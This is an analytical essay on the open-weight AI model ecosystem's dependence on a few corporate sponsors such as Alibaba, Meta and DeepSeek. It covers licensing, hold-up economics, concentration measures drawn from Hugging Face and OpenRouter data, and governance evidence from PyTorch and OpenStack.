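# Dependence of the open-weight ecosystem on a few corporate sponsors and its safety consequences

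## What an open-weight release grants and what the company keeps

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China have released such models, and startups, universities, hospitals and hobbyists adapt them. Few of these users could have trained a comparable model. They depend on a sponsor, the company that pays for a model family and decides what to release, and often their only connection to it is the licence that came with the download.

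Economists have long studied this kind of dependence in ordinary software, where the main concerns are money and wasted work. With AI models, it also affects safety, because the company that trains a model chooses its training data and safeguards, and outside researchers can examine the internals of only the models they are allowed to download.

### Weights, base models and derivatives

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake. The trained weights hold nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another of the same design, so anyone who has the weights file and a modest amount of code to run it has the model.

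Most of the computing goes into the first stage, pre-training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network to give it broad competence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science written for governments, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiology images, and needs far less computing power. This difference in cost is why most people adapt somebody else's model.

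The term "base model" has two uses. In the *International AI Safety Report* it means the direct product of pre-training. People who share models use it more loosely, for whatever model a new one started from, and this looser sense is the one that matters for dependence. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation of the main site for publishing open models, lists four ways in which a new model can relate to its base:

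- a fine-tune, made by further training;
- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the original;
- a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware;
- a merge, which combines two or more models.

All four are derivatives. A derivative can also serve as a base, so the family trees grow several generations deep. In the site's own example of a merge, one parent is a model whose name marks it as a version of Mistral 7B. Uploaders choose whether to name a base model, so some of the ancestry goes unrecorded.

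### Why open-weight is less than open-source

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, uses "open-weight" for any release whose trained parameters people can download or run locally. A release can qualify even if its training data and code are unpublished and its licence is restrictive.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more than published weights for an AI system to count as open source. Its definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Weights alone are a poor basis for studying or modifying a system, so the developer must also publish the complete code used to train and run it, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent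 system".

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release all their training data. In the accompanying answers to common questions, the Initiative allows a developer to withhold medical records, for instance, if the description of the data would let another hospital assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. Some critics want all the data released, but the Initiative replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems that need only open data. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Google's older T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

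Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the data recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fuller release from Switzerland, with weights and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and every training dataset identified and public. The developers still ask users to accept a use policy before downloading the model.

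Licensing and disclosure are separate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. These licences let people use a model for almost anything, but a model whose training data is secret is still only open-weight. Other sponsors attach conditions. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), Meta required services with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain an additional licence for Llama 3, and barred everyone from using the model to improve competing ones.

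The legal basis of all these licences is also uncertain. No settled law establishes that copyright applies to weights, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that if it does not, open-source licences that rest on copyright cannot govern them. People with rights in the training data may have claims of their own, whatever the model's licence permits.

James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls the usual arrangement "open distribution". Users can run the model privately on their own machines but cannot find out what went into it. The Open Source Initiative goes further and describes what outsiders can contribute to an open-weight model as superficial fine-tuning. That probably understates the value of fine-tuning, which people have used to adapt models to neglected languages and to medical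 note-taking. But the objection holds for changes that require going back to the beginning of training, and those changes matter a great deal when a sponsor leaves.

### Access rights and control rights

*Igniting Innovation*, by the economists Yue and Nagle (2025), distinguishes access rights from control rights, which the word "open" tends to conflate. Access rights let people use and modify what a company has already released, while control rights let someone decide what happens to the technology later, when questions arise that nobody could have settled in advance. Yue and Nagle needed the distinction to study PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit that was free both before and after Meta handed its governance to a foundation in 2022. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) traces the distinction to a 2010 paper by Kevin Boudreau, which separated granting access to a platform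 from giving up control of it.

Access to an open-weight model is unusually durable because nobody can recall all the copies once the weights are public. A hosting site can take the model down, which will stop casual users, but anyone with a stored copy can keep using it and pass it to others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or stop users from removing the safeguards.

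The sponsor still decides whether to make another version of the model, how large to make it, how long after the announcement to release the weights, and which licence to use. It can keep a flagship closed, as Alibaba at first did with Qwen 3.8-Max. It usually also keeps the training data and recipe, which an outsider would need to make the next version without the sponsor.

In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction from the user's perspective. They trained a small search model from scratch to avoid relying on any company's weights, and they distinguish openness, which concerns access, from sovereignty, which concerns control. Neither guarantees the other. A closed laboratory can fully control its own models without publishing anything, and a university can have every file of a fully open model but lack the computers to rebuild it.

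### Hold-up

Suppose a firm sells software to hospitals. It downloads a free model, fine-tunes it to draft discharge summaries, and spends a year having clinicians check the results. Then the sponsor releases a much better version under a licence the firm cannot accept, perhaps because it rules out medical use. The firm keeps the old model, and everything built on it still works, but the firm has no say over the new one.

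Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. One party makes an investment that would be worth much less elsewhere, and another party that controls something the investor needs can then change the terms. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) credits Oliver Williamson with putting this problem at the centre of the theory of the firm. It arises because contracts are incomplete, since nobody can specify in advance what should happen in every case. A free download is an extreme example because the sponsor has usually promised nothing about later versions.

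An example with invented numbers shows where the loss comes from. Suppose adapting and checking a model costs the firm 40, and the sponsor's model and a rival's would each be worth 100 to it once adapted. At first the firm can pick either, so neither company can impose a costly condition without losing the firm. A year after the firm has spent the 40 on the sponsor's model, the sponsor's new version is worth 100 to it, if upgrading costs nothing extra. The old version, which is falling behind, is worth 70, and the rival's model is worth 60 because the firm would have to spend the 40 again. The sponsor can therefore attach conditions to the new version that cost the firm up to 30 before the firm does better by keeping the old one. If the firm had rented the model over the internet and had no copy to fall back on, the limit would be 40.

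The right to keep the old weights therefore protects the firm, in this case by 10, but the protection shrinks as the old model loses value. Once that value falls below 60, the copy adds nothing to the firm's bargaining position, and only the cost of switching limits what the sponsor can ask. If the firm cannot accept the licence at any price, it is left with 70 instead of the 100 it might have had. That loss is the same whether the sponsor meant to exploit its users or closed the model for unrelated reasons.

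A user's exposure depends on how much of its investment would carry over to another model. The hospital firm could reuse its test cases and its clinicians' corrections, but not its fine-tuned weights. Yue and Nagle make a related distinction for software. A company that only uses an open tool through its standard interface has a good fallback, because the interface rarely changes much. A chipmaker that has written code to make its hardware work with the tool is in a weaker position, because the sponsor can drop support for that hardware. By analogy, someone who only sends prompts to an open-weight model can swap it for another fairly easily, while a research group that has spent two years on tools for examining one model family's internals would lose more by switching.

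The theory predicts that people who foresee hold-up will invest too little. If that carries over to AI models, outsiders will do too little work specific to one sponsor's model family, including some safety work. But in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart argues that splitting the rights to decide what a contract left open is only sometimes best, and that it is sometimes more efficient for one owner to hold them all. A sponsor that gave up control might also lose its reason to pay for the next model.

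### The argument to test

The case for worrying about a handful of sponsors, as a matter of safety and not only of commerce, has four premises:

1. Most use and adaptation of open-weight models rests on base models from a few companies.
2. Each of these companies alone decides whether, when and on what terms its next model appears.
3. Those who depend on the models cannot replace the next one by forking the last.
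4. Safety measures, norms and outside research depend on what these companies release.

If all of this is true, one company's business decision can change the safety of the whole ecosystem, for better or worse.

The claim about concentration would fail if downloads and derivatives were spread over many suppliers. It would weaken if the commonly cited counts were misleading, for example because automated systems generate most downloads while people use a wider mix of models for their work. Rapid turnover among the leading suppliers would show that users can switch models, but the market could still be concentrated at every moment.

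The best evidence against the claim that each company alone decides on releases would be a binding commitment, such as a licence that covers future versions or a foundation in which outsiders vote on them. A sponsor's public statement that it believes in openness would be weak evidence, since the sponsor can change its mind. If governments can order or forbid a release, they share control with the company, and the ecosystem depends on a state as well as a sponsor.

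A fork is an independently maintained continuation of a project, started from a copy. A copy of open-source code gives newcomers what the original developers had to work with, but a copy of a model's weights gives them much less. Lin and colleagues point out that the holder of a released model can continue training it but cannot rebuild it with a different mix of data or try another architecture. They warn of a "dead end" for organisations that only fine-tune one company's successive releases. The premise that a fork of released weights cannot keep up with the sponsor would be refuted if a group started from such weights and kept pace with the sponsor's later models across a range of tasks for more than one release cycle. The premise would become irrelevant if the cost of pre-training fell far enough for users to train their own next model, because they would not need a fork.

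The premise about safety combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. It is quite possible, for example, that sponsors matter a great deal for research but rather little for safeguards in practice. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) makes the general argument that when developers share neither data nor code, their decisions become everyone else's defaults. But a default matters only if people keep it. If the makers of derivatives routinely remove the sponsor's safeguards or add better ones, the sponsor's choices count for less than the premise implies. They also count for less if norms come mainly from regulators or from companies with closed models. The claim about research would be weaker if scientists could get the same results from small, fully open models such as OLMo.

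The argument also moves from premises about a few companies to a conclusion about one, which leaves a gap. If several sponsors offer models of similar quality and users can switch easily, the departure of any one sponsor might have little effect. The conclusion follows only if switching is slow or difficult, or if the sponsors respond to the same pressures and pull back at the same time.

It is also unclear whether dependence on a few sponsors makes open models safer or less safe. When a sponsor removes dangerous material before pre-training, every derivative inherits that choice. A sponsor that stops releasing its strongest models may keep them from attackers, but also from researchers who depend on them. The best evidence would come from past cases in which a major sponsor stopped releasing models. If the safeguards in other people's derivatives, the misuse of open models and the output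 of independent researchers all stayed much the same afterward, some link between dependence and safety is weaker than it looks.

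## How concentrated the supply of open-weight models is

Of the four premises, the easiest to check against data is that most use and adaptation of open-weight models depends on base models from a few companies. Hugging Face counts how often people download each model, and a derivative's page often names its base model. Yet the two most thorough studies of these records seem to contradict each other. One reports that large companies lost most of their market share to individuals and volunteer groups after 2022, while the other reports that more than two thirds of new adaptations start from a single company's models.

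### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers. A monopoly scores 1, and a market with very many small suppliers scores close to 0. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest suppliers.

Suppose one company's models are the base for 69% of new derivatives, two others have 11% and 10%, and ten more have 1% each. The HHI is 0.69² + 0.11² + 0.10² + 10 × 0.01², or about 0.50. Ten equal suppliers would give 0.10. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, so these thirteen suppliers are about as concentrated as two equal ones.

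The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all suppliers, large and small. It is the average difference between the shares of every possible pair of suppliers, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all shares are equal and approaches 1 if one supplier has nearly everything. The two measures can disagree badly, as four invented markets show:

| Invented market | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
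| Ten equal suppliers | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two equal suppliers | 0.50 | 0 |
| 69%, 11%, 10% and ten at 1% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus 87 suppliers with almost no users | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The HHI and the largest supplier's share are more informative measures of dependence on sponsors than the Gini coefficient, which moves towards 1 when suppliers that nobody uses are added, even though nobody's dependence has changed. Hugging Face has many such suppliers. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news account of the site's mid-2026 report, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of models take 99.2% of all downloads. These figures don't show how many suppliers account for most downloads, because 1.5% of nearly three million models is more than 40,000, which could belong to three suppliers or to thousands.

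### Diffusion across the whole site

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 97.6% of downloads, or about 2.2 billion.

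Longpre and colleagues also had to account for software that keeps downloading old models nobody uses. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M in its automated tests. They therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The broad pattern stays the same, although without a limit, old models for search and classification make up a much larger share of downloads.

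Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads, and the hundred largest developers for over 90%. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was then released, and thousands of people made adapters and fine-tunes for it, many for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than 50%. Among the most popular models, which annotators examined by hand, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from about 17% to 39%.

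Concentration started to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%, about 14% together. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may be the start of a new consolidation, but concentration was still low. The shares they publish for the ten largest accounts imply an HHI of roughly 0.05, the same as a market with about twenty equal suppliers. On these numbers alone, the claim that the ecosystem depends on a few corporate sponsors would look weak.

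### Dominance among language models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a much narrower group, about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand left out embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for searching or sorting) and image generators, reasoning that small specialised models can dominate the counts while having little effect on how the technology advances. The report grew out of the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models, so they have some interest in showing a Chinese lead, though they publish the list of models they track.

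By March 2026, Qwen models had accumulated 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models 476 million. Qwen had overtaken Llama only in September 2025. In February 2026 alone, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice the combined total for the next eight organisations.

The gap in derivatives is even wider. Lambert and Brand counted a fine-tune or adapter if it had more than five downloads and its page named a tracked model as its base. They excluded copies that only convert a model to a format for personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Google's Gemma models held about 10%. These shares roughly match the illustration above, so the HHI for new language-model derivatives was close to 0.5 that month.

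February was a good month for Qwen because Alibaba had just released Qwen 3.5, but Lambert and Brand describe 40% as the floor for Qwen's share from May 2025 onward. Even a 40% share puts the HHI at 0.16 or more by itself, equivalent to at most about six equal suppliers. In an earlier commentary on the same data, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, they observe that fine-tuning became concentrated on five organisations' models during 2025 (Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek), even though many more organisations were releasing models.

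Alibaba's lead does not extend to the largest models. DeepSeek had 47% of tracked downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, while Alibaba's Qwen led among those below ten billion, with 44%. Models of such different sizes cannot replace each other (DeepSeek's flagship is too large for a laptop, for example), so each company is harder to replace than a list of rivals suggests. Dependence on Chinese sponsors is also strong among the largest models. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. The exceptions were a few original models from Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI.

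### Why the two counts differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different kinds of model. Longpre and colleagues included models that detect objects in photographs, transcribe speech or sort documents. Text-generation models made up only about 20% of downloads among the popular models they annotated for 2025. A company with half of all text-generation downloads would therefore have had about 10% of the total, so one company could have a near-monopoly in language models even if the overall market were diverse.

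The studies also measure different activities. A download may come from a person trying out a model or a script fetching the same file every night. A derivative is better evidence of dependence because it shows that someone put work into adapting a particular model. Counting derivatives is still a rough measure, because a hobbyist's adapter counts as much as a model that a hospital uses every day.

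The third difference is who gets credit for downloads of an adapted model. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model and uploads the result, its downloads can count for the volunteer or for Alibaba. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an editorial that an AI system compiled from Hugging Face's public statistics, credits every download to the developer of the original base model, which gave Qwen 51% of language-model downloads in September 2026. Copies on other people's accounts made up 38% of those Qwen downloads, so crediting the uploader would cut Qwen's share to about 32%. Other people's copies made up 70% of downloads for Mistral and only 8% for OpenAI.

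Neither way of assigning credit is always right. The popular DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own reasoning model. Crediting the developer of the original base model assigns all of the distilled model's downloads to Alibaba, although many people presumably chose it for DeepSeek's additional training.

Longpre and colleagues credited the original developer in their chart of developers' shares over time, so the decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI is not simply an effect of counting uploaders. But their rule, which the later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* sets out in full, depends on good records. It traces each model back through its parents to one with no known parent, using the first parent listed if there are several. If no parent is on record, the uploader keeps the credit. Everyone who adapts a Llama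 or Qwen model without naming it therefore counts as an independent developer, which makes the market look more diverse than it is. The 14% for DeepSeek and Qwen probably understates their role too, because the ranking it comes from appears to credit uploaders. The largest account in that ranking, with 16.4%, belongs to a group that converts other developers' models.

The two findings are compatible because many more people adapt and distribute models now than in 2021, but most of those who adapt language models start with models from a few companies. Even the boom in image models, which did most to spread downloads among individuals, consisted largely of adaptations of one family, Stable Diffusion. The premise holds for language models, which are the main concern in debates about the safety of open weights.

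### Downloads and actual use

All of this relies on activity on Hugging Face, which is an imperfect measure of what people use. Hugging Face counts any web request to a model's files as a download, so automated tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. Cloud providers keep copies too, and some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

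Download shares depend on how researchers clean the data. Longpre and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of recent downloads. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% from the same project. The Decoder's figures add up to about six billion downloads, nearly three times the paper's total, so they probably come from the project's public dashboard, which does not remove repeat downloads. Lambert and Brand filtered out suspicious spikes in the data up to July 2025 but not afterwards, and about two thirds of Qwen's 942 million downloads came from the unfiltered period. The change applied to every model family, so it may not have favoured Qwen, but Qwen has many popular small models, which attract the most automated traffic.

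Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models running on other companies' servers, provide an independent check. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Lambert and Brand obtained its monthly figures for the ten most-used open models. DeepSeek had 75.6% of the ten models' combined tokens in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2%. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, which means only that no Llama model was still in the top ten.

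Alibaba's Qwen dominates downloads and derivatives but does not lead in usage on OpenRouter. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu as the makers of OpenRouter's six most popular models in mid-2026, and does not mention Alibaba. In Mozilla's figures for August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That month DeepSeek also became the first open-model developer to lead OpenRouter in requests, ending Google's 51-week lead.

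Part of the explanation is that people have little reason to pay OpenRouter for a small model they can run on their own machine, so they use it for large models, where DeepSeek and its rivals are strong. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited range of models and users and is skewed towards models that are hard to access elsewhere. Lambert and Brand, however, conclude that all the available measures show the same trends. That is true of the shift from American to Chinese models, but which Chinese company ranks first depends on the measure.

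Supply is concentrated by either measure, but the leaders change much faster on OpenRouter. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and a month later that model accounted for all of the company's 27.2% share. This fits the earlier point about hold-up, that users who only send prompts to a model can replace it fairly easily.

### Three leaders in two years

The lead in derivatives has also changed hands, though more slowly. Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new language-model derivatives in December 2023. Meta had the lead by the second half of 2024, and Alibaba by 2025. No sponsor's lead has been secure so far, which is evidence against the idea that one company could lock in its users for long. But the market was fairly concentrated under all three. The leader's share alone puts the HHI at a minimum of 0.32 at Mistral's peak, 0.19 at Meta's and 0.48 at Alibaba's.

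It is less clear that existing users switched. In The Stochastic Parrot's figures, monthly downloads of Meta's models and their derivatives fell by only 19% between September 2025 and September 2026, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million. Meta's share of language-model downloads dropped from about 16% to under 5%, mostly because total downloads grew 2.8-fold. Newcomers may have chosen Qwen while people who had already built on Llama stayed with it, or many of the remaining Llama downloads may come from old scripts. The counts cannot distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters because only the departure of existing users would show that leaving a sponsor is easy.

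Figures from the second half of 2026 show no sign that Alibaba's lead is shrinking:

- Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models. This was 2.6 times the figure for all of Meta's models. Google had 82,506.
- By the end of November the number for Qwen had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese summary of the site's autumn report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).
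- Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, puts Qwen's downloads at more than three billion in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

Qwen has less than twice as many derivatives as Google in the August count, while Lambert and Brand's shares for February imply a ratio of seven to one. The August count includes everything people have built on each company's models over the years, whereas the February shares cover only that month's new work on language models. There is more reason to be cautious about sponsors' own numbers. Alibaba told Rai that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice what Hugging Face counted in the same month.

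Western companies released several new open models in the autumn. By the end of November, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million. Those are respectable numbers for single new models, but The Stochastic Parrot's shares imply about 450 million downloads for the whole Qwen family in September alone.

### Dependence on hosts and repackagers

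Most users get open-weight models through Hugging Face, which hosts nearly everyone else's base models but is not a major supplier of its own. It has more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for hosting would be very high on any plausible estimate, although nobody seems to have calculated one. If Hugging Face removed a model or changed its terms, sponsors could publish elsewhere, so dependence on it is easier to escape than dependence on the company that trains the models. The main losses would be convenience and the shared record of which model was derived from which.

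Nearly all the evidence about concentration also comes from that record. Longpre and colleagues relied on internal logs, and four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand got their historical data from Hugging Face and their token data from OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August 2026. If either firm stopped sharing its data, outsiders would find it much harder to tell how dependent the ecosystem was on any one sponsor. The download history also covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so it omits models that sponsors had removed, even for the period when they were available.

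Repackagers, the other intermediaries, convert models into formats that run faster or fit on ordinary computers, mostly by quantizing them. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Another repackager, Unsloth, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August 2026 count.

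Repackagers influence which models ordinary users can run soon after a release, and users trust them to convert the files correctly. A mistake or a malicious change in a popular conversion would reach many people who never looked at the original. But quantizing a model costs very little compared with training one, and anyone with the original weights can do it, so users could replace a repackager fairly quickly. Repackagers could not replace a sponsor, because if Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen weights, Unsloth and the others would have no new ones to convert.

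## What one company's control does to an open software project

A few companies supply most base models, but this does not show that their control changes what anyone else does. The best evidence of such an effect comes from ordinary software, where public records show who contributed to a project and when, and where control has sometimes changed hands. The most informative cases are projects that kept the same free licence throughout, because the licence cannot explain any change in outsiders' behaviour after control changed. Redis, Terraform and Elasticsearch are less informative because their owners put later versions under stricter licences.

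### PyTorch before and after the handover

Most AI researchers build and train neural networks with PyTorch, which Meta's engineers created. Meta's employees have made about 71% of its commits, the sets of changes that developers submit to a shared code base. In September 2022 Meta handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects. A governing board took over the high-level decisions. Its first members were Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

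Yue and Nagle collected data on contributions to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023. The data cover 4,138 people, of whom 1,402 worked for Meta, 569 for other companies and 145 for universities. The other 2,022 had no known employer, and most of them contributed only once. Yue and Nagle also followed TensorFlow, the rival toolkit that Google controls, and identified 72 outside firms across the two projects.

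Meta and the Linux Foundation had agreed on the handover in principle by spring 2022 and had approached a few other companies. Yue and Nagle therefore treated April to September 2022 as a transition, and compared the months before it with the year after. They used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change in the group of interest and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. In simplified form, the equation they estimated is:

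Y_it = β₁(Group_i × Transition_t) + β₂(Group_i × After_t) + γ_i + δ_t + error

Y is 1 if person i made a commit in month t and 0 otherwise. γ accounts for lasting differences between people, and δ accounts for anything that affected everyone in a given month. β₂ is then the extra change in the group of interest after the handover.

After the transition, the chance that a contributor from an outside company made a commit in any given month rose from about 11% to about 15%. Yue and Nagle report this as a 25.7% increase, but they divide by the later level. Relative to the earlier level, the increase is nearer 35%. Part of the rise was general, since it also appeared among people with no known employer. The remaining 3.1 percentage points are suggestive, but they are only one and a half times their standard error, so they could be due to chance. The estimate for the transition months is about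 the same size and is statistically significant.

The split between types of company is much clearer. Yue and Nagle's estimates imply these monthly chances that a contributor was active:

| Project and employer | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, chip makers | 10.2% | 19.9% | +9.7 |
| PyTorch, other outside firms | 12.3% | 10.4% | −1.9 |
| TensorFlow, chip makers | 17.8% | 14.3% | −3.5 |
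| TensorFlow, other outside firms | 9.5% | 4.2% | −5.3 |

Chip makers' participation in PyTorch roughly doubled, while that of cloud providers and app developers fell slightly. (Yue and Nagle put the chip makers' increase at 47%, which looks too low given their own estimates.) The TensorFlow rows are evidence that this increase wasn't just part of the rush into AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about two months after the handover. If that rush had led chip makers to invest in any AI software, they should have pulled ahead of other firms on TensorFlow too. They gained 11.6 points on other firms in PyTorch but only 1.8 in TensorFlow, and the gap of 9.8 points is more than three times its standard error.

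### Why chip makers responded and users did not

Hold-up predicts that chip makers, rather than app developers, would respond to a neutral foundation, because a sponsor can drop support for a chip maker's hardware but rarely changes the standard interface that app developers rely on. To make its processors run PyTorch well, a chip maker has to write code deep inside the toolkit, for basic arithmetic, memory management and the compilers that translate programs into instructions for the chip, and that code is worth little anywhere else. If firms had responded because they liked the idea of a neutral foundation or wanted publicity, there would be no particular reason for only chip makers to do so.

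Interviews with contributors suggest that chip makers worried about Meta's decisions. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye et al., 2024) reports interviews with ten developers from outside companies who had worked on PyTorch, TensorFlow or Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using published models. One had attended regular private meetings with PyTorch's maintainers and described lobbying Meta to confine AMD's changes to AMD's own part of the code. Developers without that access found some discussions hard to join because following them required information that the chip makers had not published.

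Nvidia was the only chip maker that contributed less after the handover. Until March 2021 its graphics processors were the only ones with full support in PyTorch, and so many people used them that Meta could hardly have dropped them. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia had little to fear from Meta and lost influence when its competitors gained a say. Their explanation fits the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

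They also checked whether chip makers were just filling gaps left by Meta's departing staff. They divided the code into 158 areas and compared the change in Meta's work with the change in everyone else's. Outside firms tended to cut back in the same areas as Meta, whereas gap-filling would have led them to do more there.

Some other checks slightly weaken the case. The Linux Foundation took technical control of PyTorch's main repository, which holds the core code, but not of the dozens of related ones. When Yue and Nagle restrict the analysis to the main repository, the chip makers' extra gain shrinks from 9.8 points to 6.3 and is only marginally significant. Google, which they count as a chip maker because it wanted PyTorch to run on its own processors, sent nearly all its commits to one of the other repositories. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could merge changes into the code.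 The rise was also larger among chip makers that had no seat on the first board than among those that did.

So the firms may have responded more to a public commitment that Meta would no longer decide alone than to any power they received. I would still count that as an effect of control, since hold-up depends on what firms expect to happen later. But this is one event in one project, and every PyTorch contributor went through it at the same time, so there is no completely unaffected group to compare them with.

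### Why the project gained so little

Meta's participation rose during the transition and then returned to about its earlier level. Its contributors had a 12.1% monthly chance of being active before the transition, 15.8% during it and 12.4% in the year after. The fall after the announcement was steep, and a number of experienced Meta maintainers made their last commits just before it. No one can tell whether the handover caused the fall. Meta chose when to hand over control, and may have done so because it already planned to spend less on the project.

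Because Meta did so much of the work, even a small cut in its contributions would matter. Over the project's history, outside companies made about 18% of commits. If their output rose by a quarter, the total would grow by about 4.5%, and a cut of just over 6% in Meta's output would cancel the gain. Yue and Nagle found little or no lasting increase in overall activity. They conclude that moving control from one company to a group shifts incentives without creating new ones, giving outsiders more reason to invest and the former owner less. They warn regulators and open-source advocates against promoting collective governance regardless of its drawbacks. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which makes this lukewarm finding about one of the foundation's best-known projects somewhat more credible.

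The true outside share is probably smaller than 18%. According to Osborne and colleagues, Meta pays a consultancy, Quansight, to work on PyTorch, and before the handover Quansight had contributed more than any company except Meta. Yue and Nagle count Quansight as an outside firm. This hardly affects their estimates of participation, because Quansight supplied only 22 of the 304 contributors from firms that don't make chips. Still, some of what looks like independent support for a sponsor's project depends on the sponsor's budget.

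Meta's position was typical of company-run AI software. Osborne and colleagues found that Google made 85% of the commits to TensorFlow and Hugging Face made 91% of those to Transformers. One TensorFlow contributor understood their own part of the project but could not see Google's plans for the whole. Users do sometimes react to such control, at least after a risk has become real. When Hugging Face changed the licence of one of its tools without consulting anyone, a start-up that relied on the tool stopped contributing to all of the company's projects.

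### A dominant company in most of OpenStack

One company loosened its control of PyTorch, but that case does not show whether such control shortens a project's life. The evidence on survival comes mainly from OpenStack, free software for running a data centre as a cloud service. NASA and the hosting company Rackspace started it in 2010, and a foundation took over the leadership two years later. Although formal control was therefore shared for most of the period that researchers studied, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found in *Companies' Participation in OSS Development* that companies made about 90% of the commits and that roughly a tenth of the companies did 80% of the work.

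*Corporate dominance in open source ecosystems* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2022) examines whether single companies dominate the separate repositories that make up OpenStack, using a measure of dominance adapted from economics. An earlier survey invitation from the same research group, *A Questionnaire about the Impact of Company's Domination on FLOSS Community*, gives the basic idea, which is the share of a project's commits or developers that comes from its biggest corporate contributor. A company can dominate in this sense without formal authority because nobody else does much of the work.

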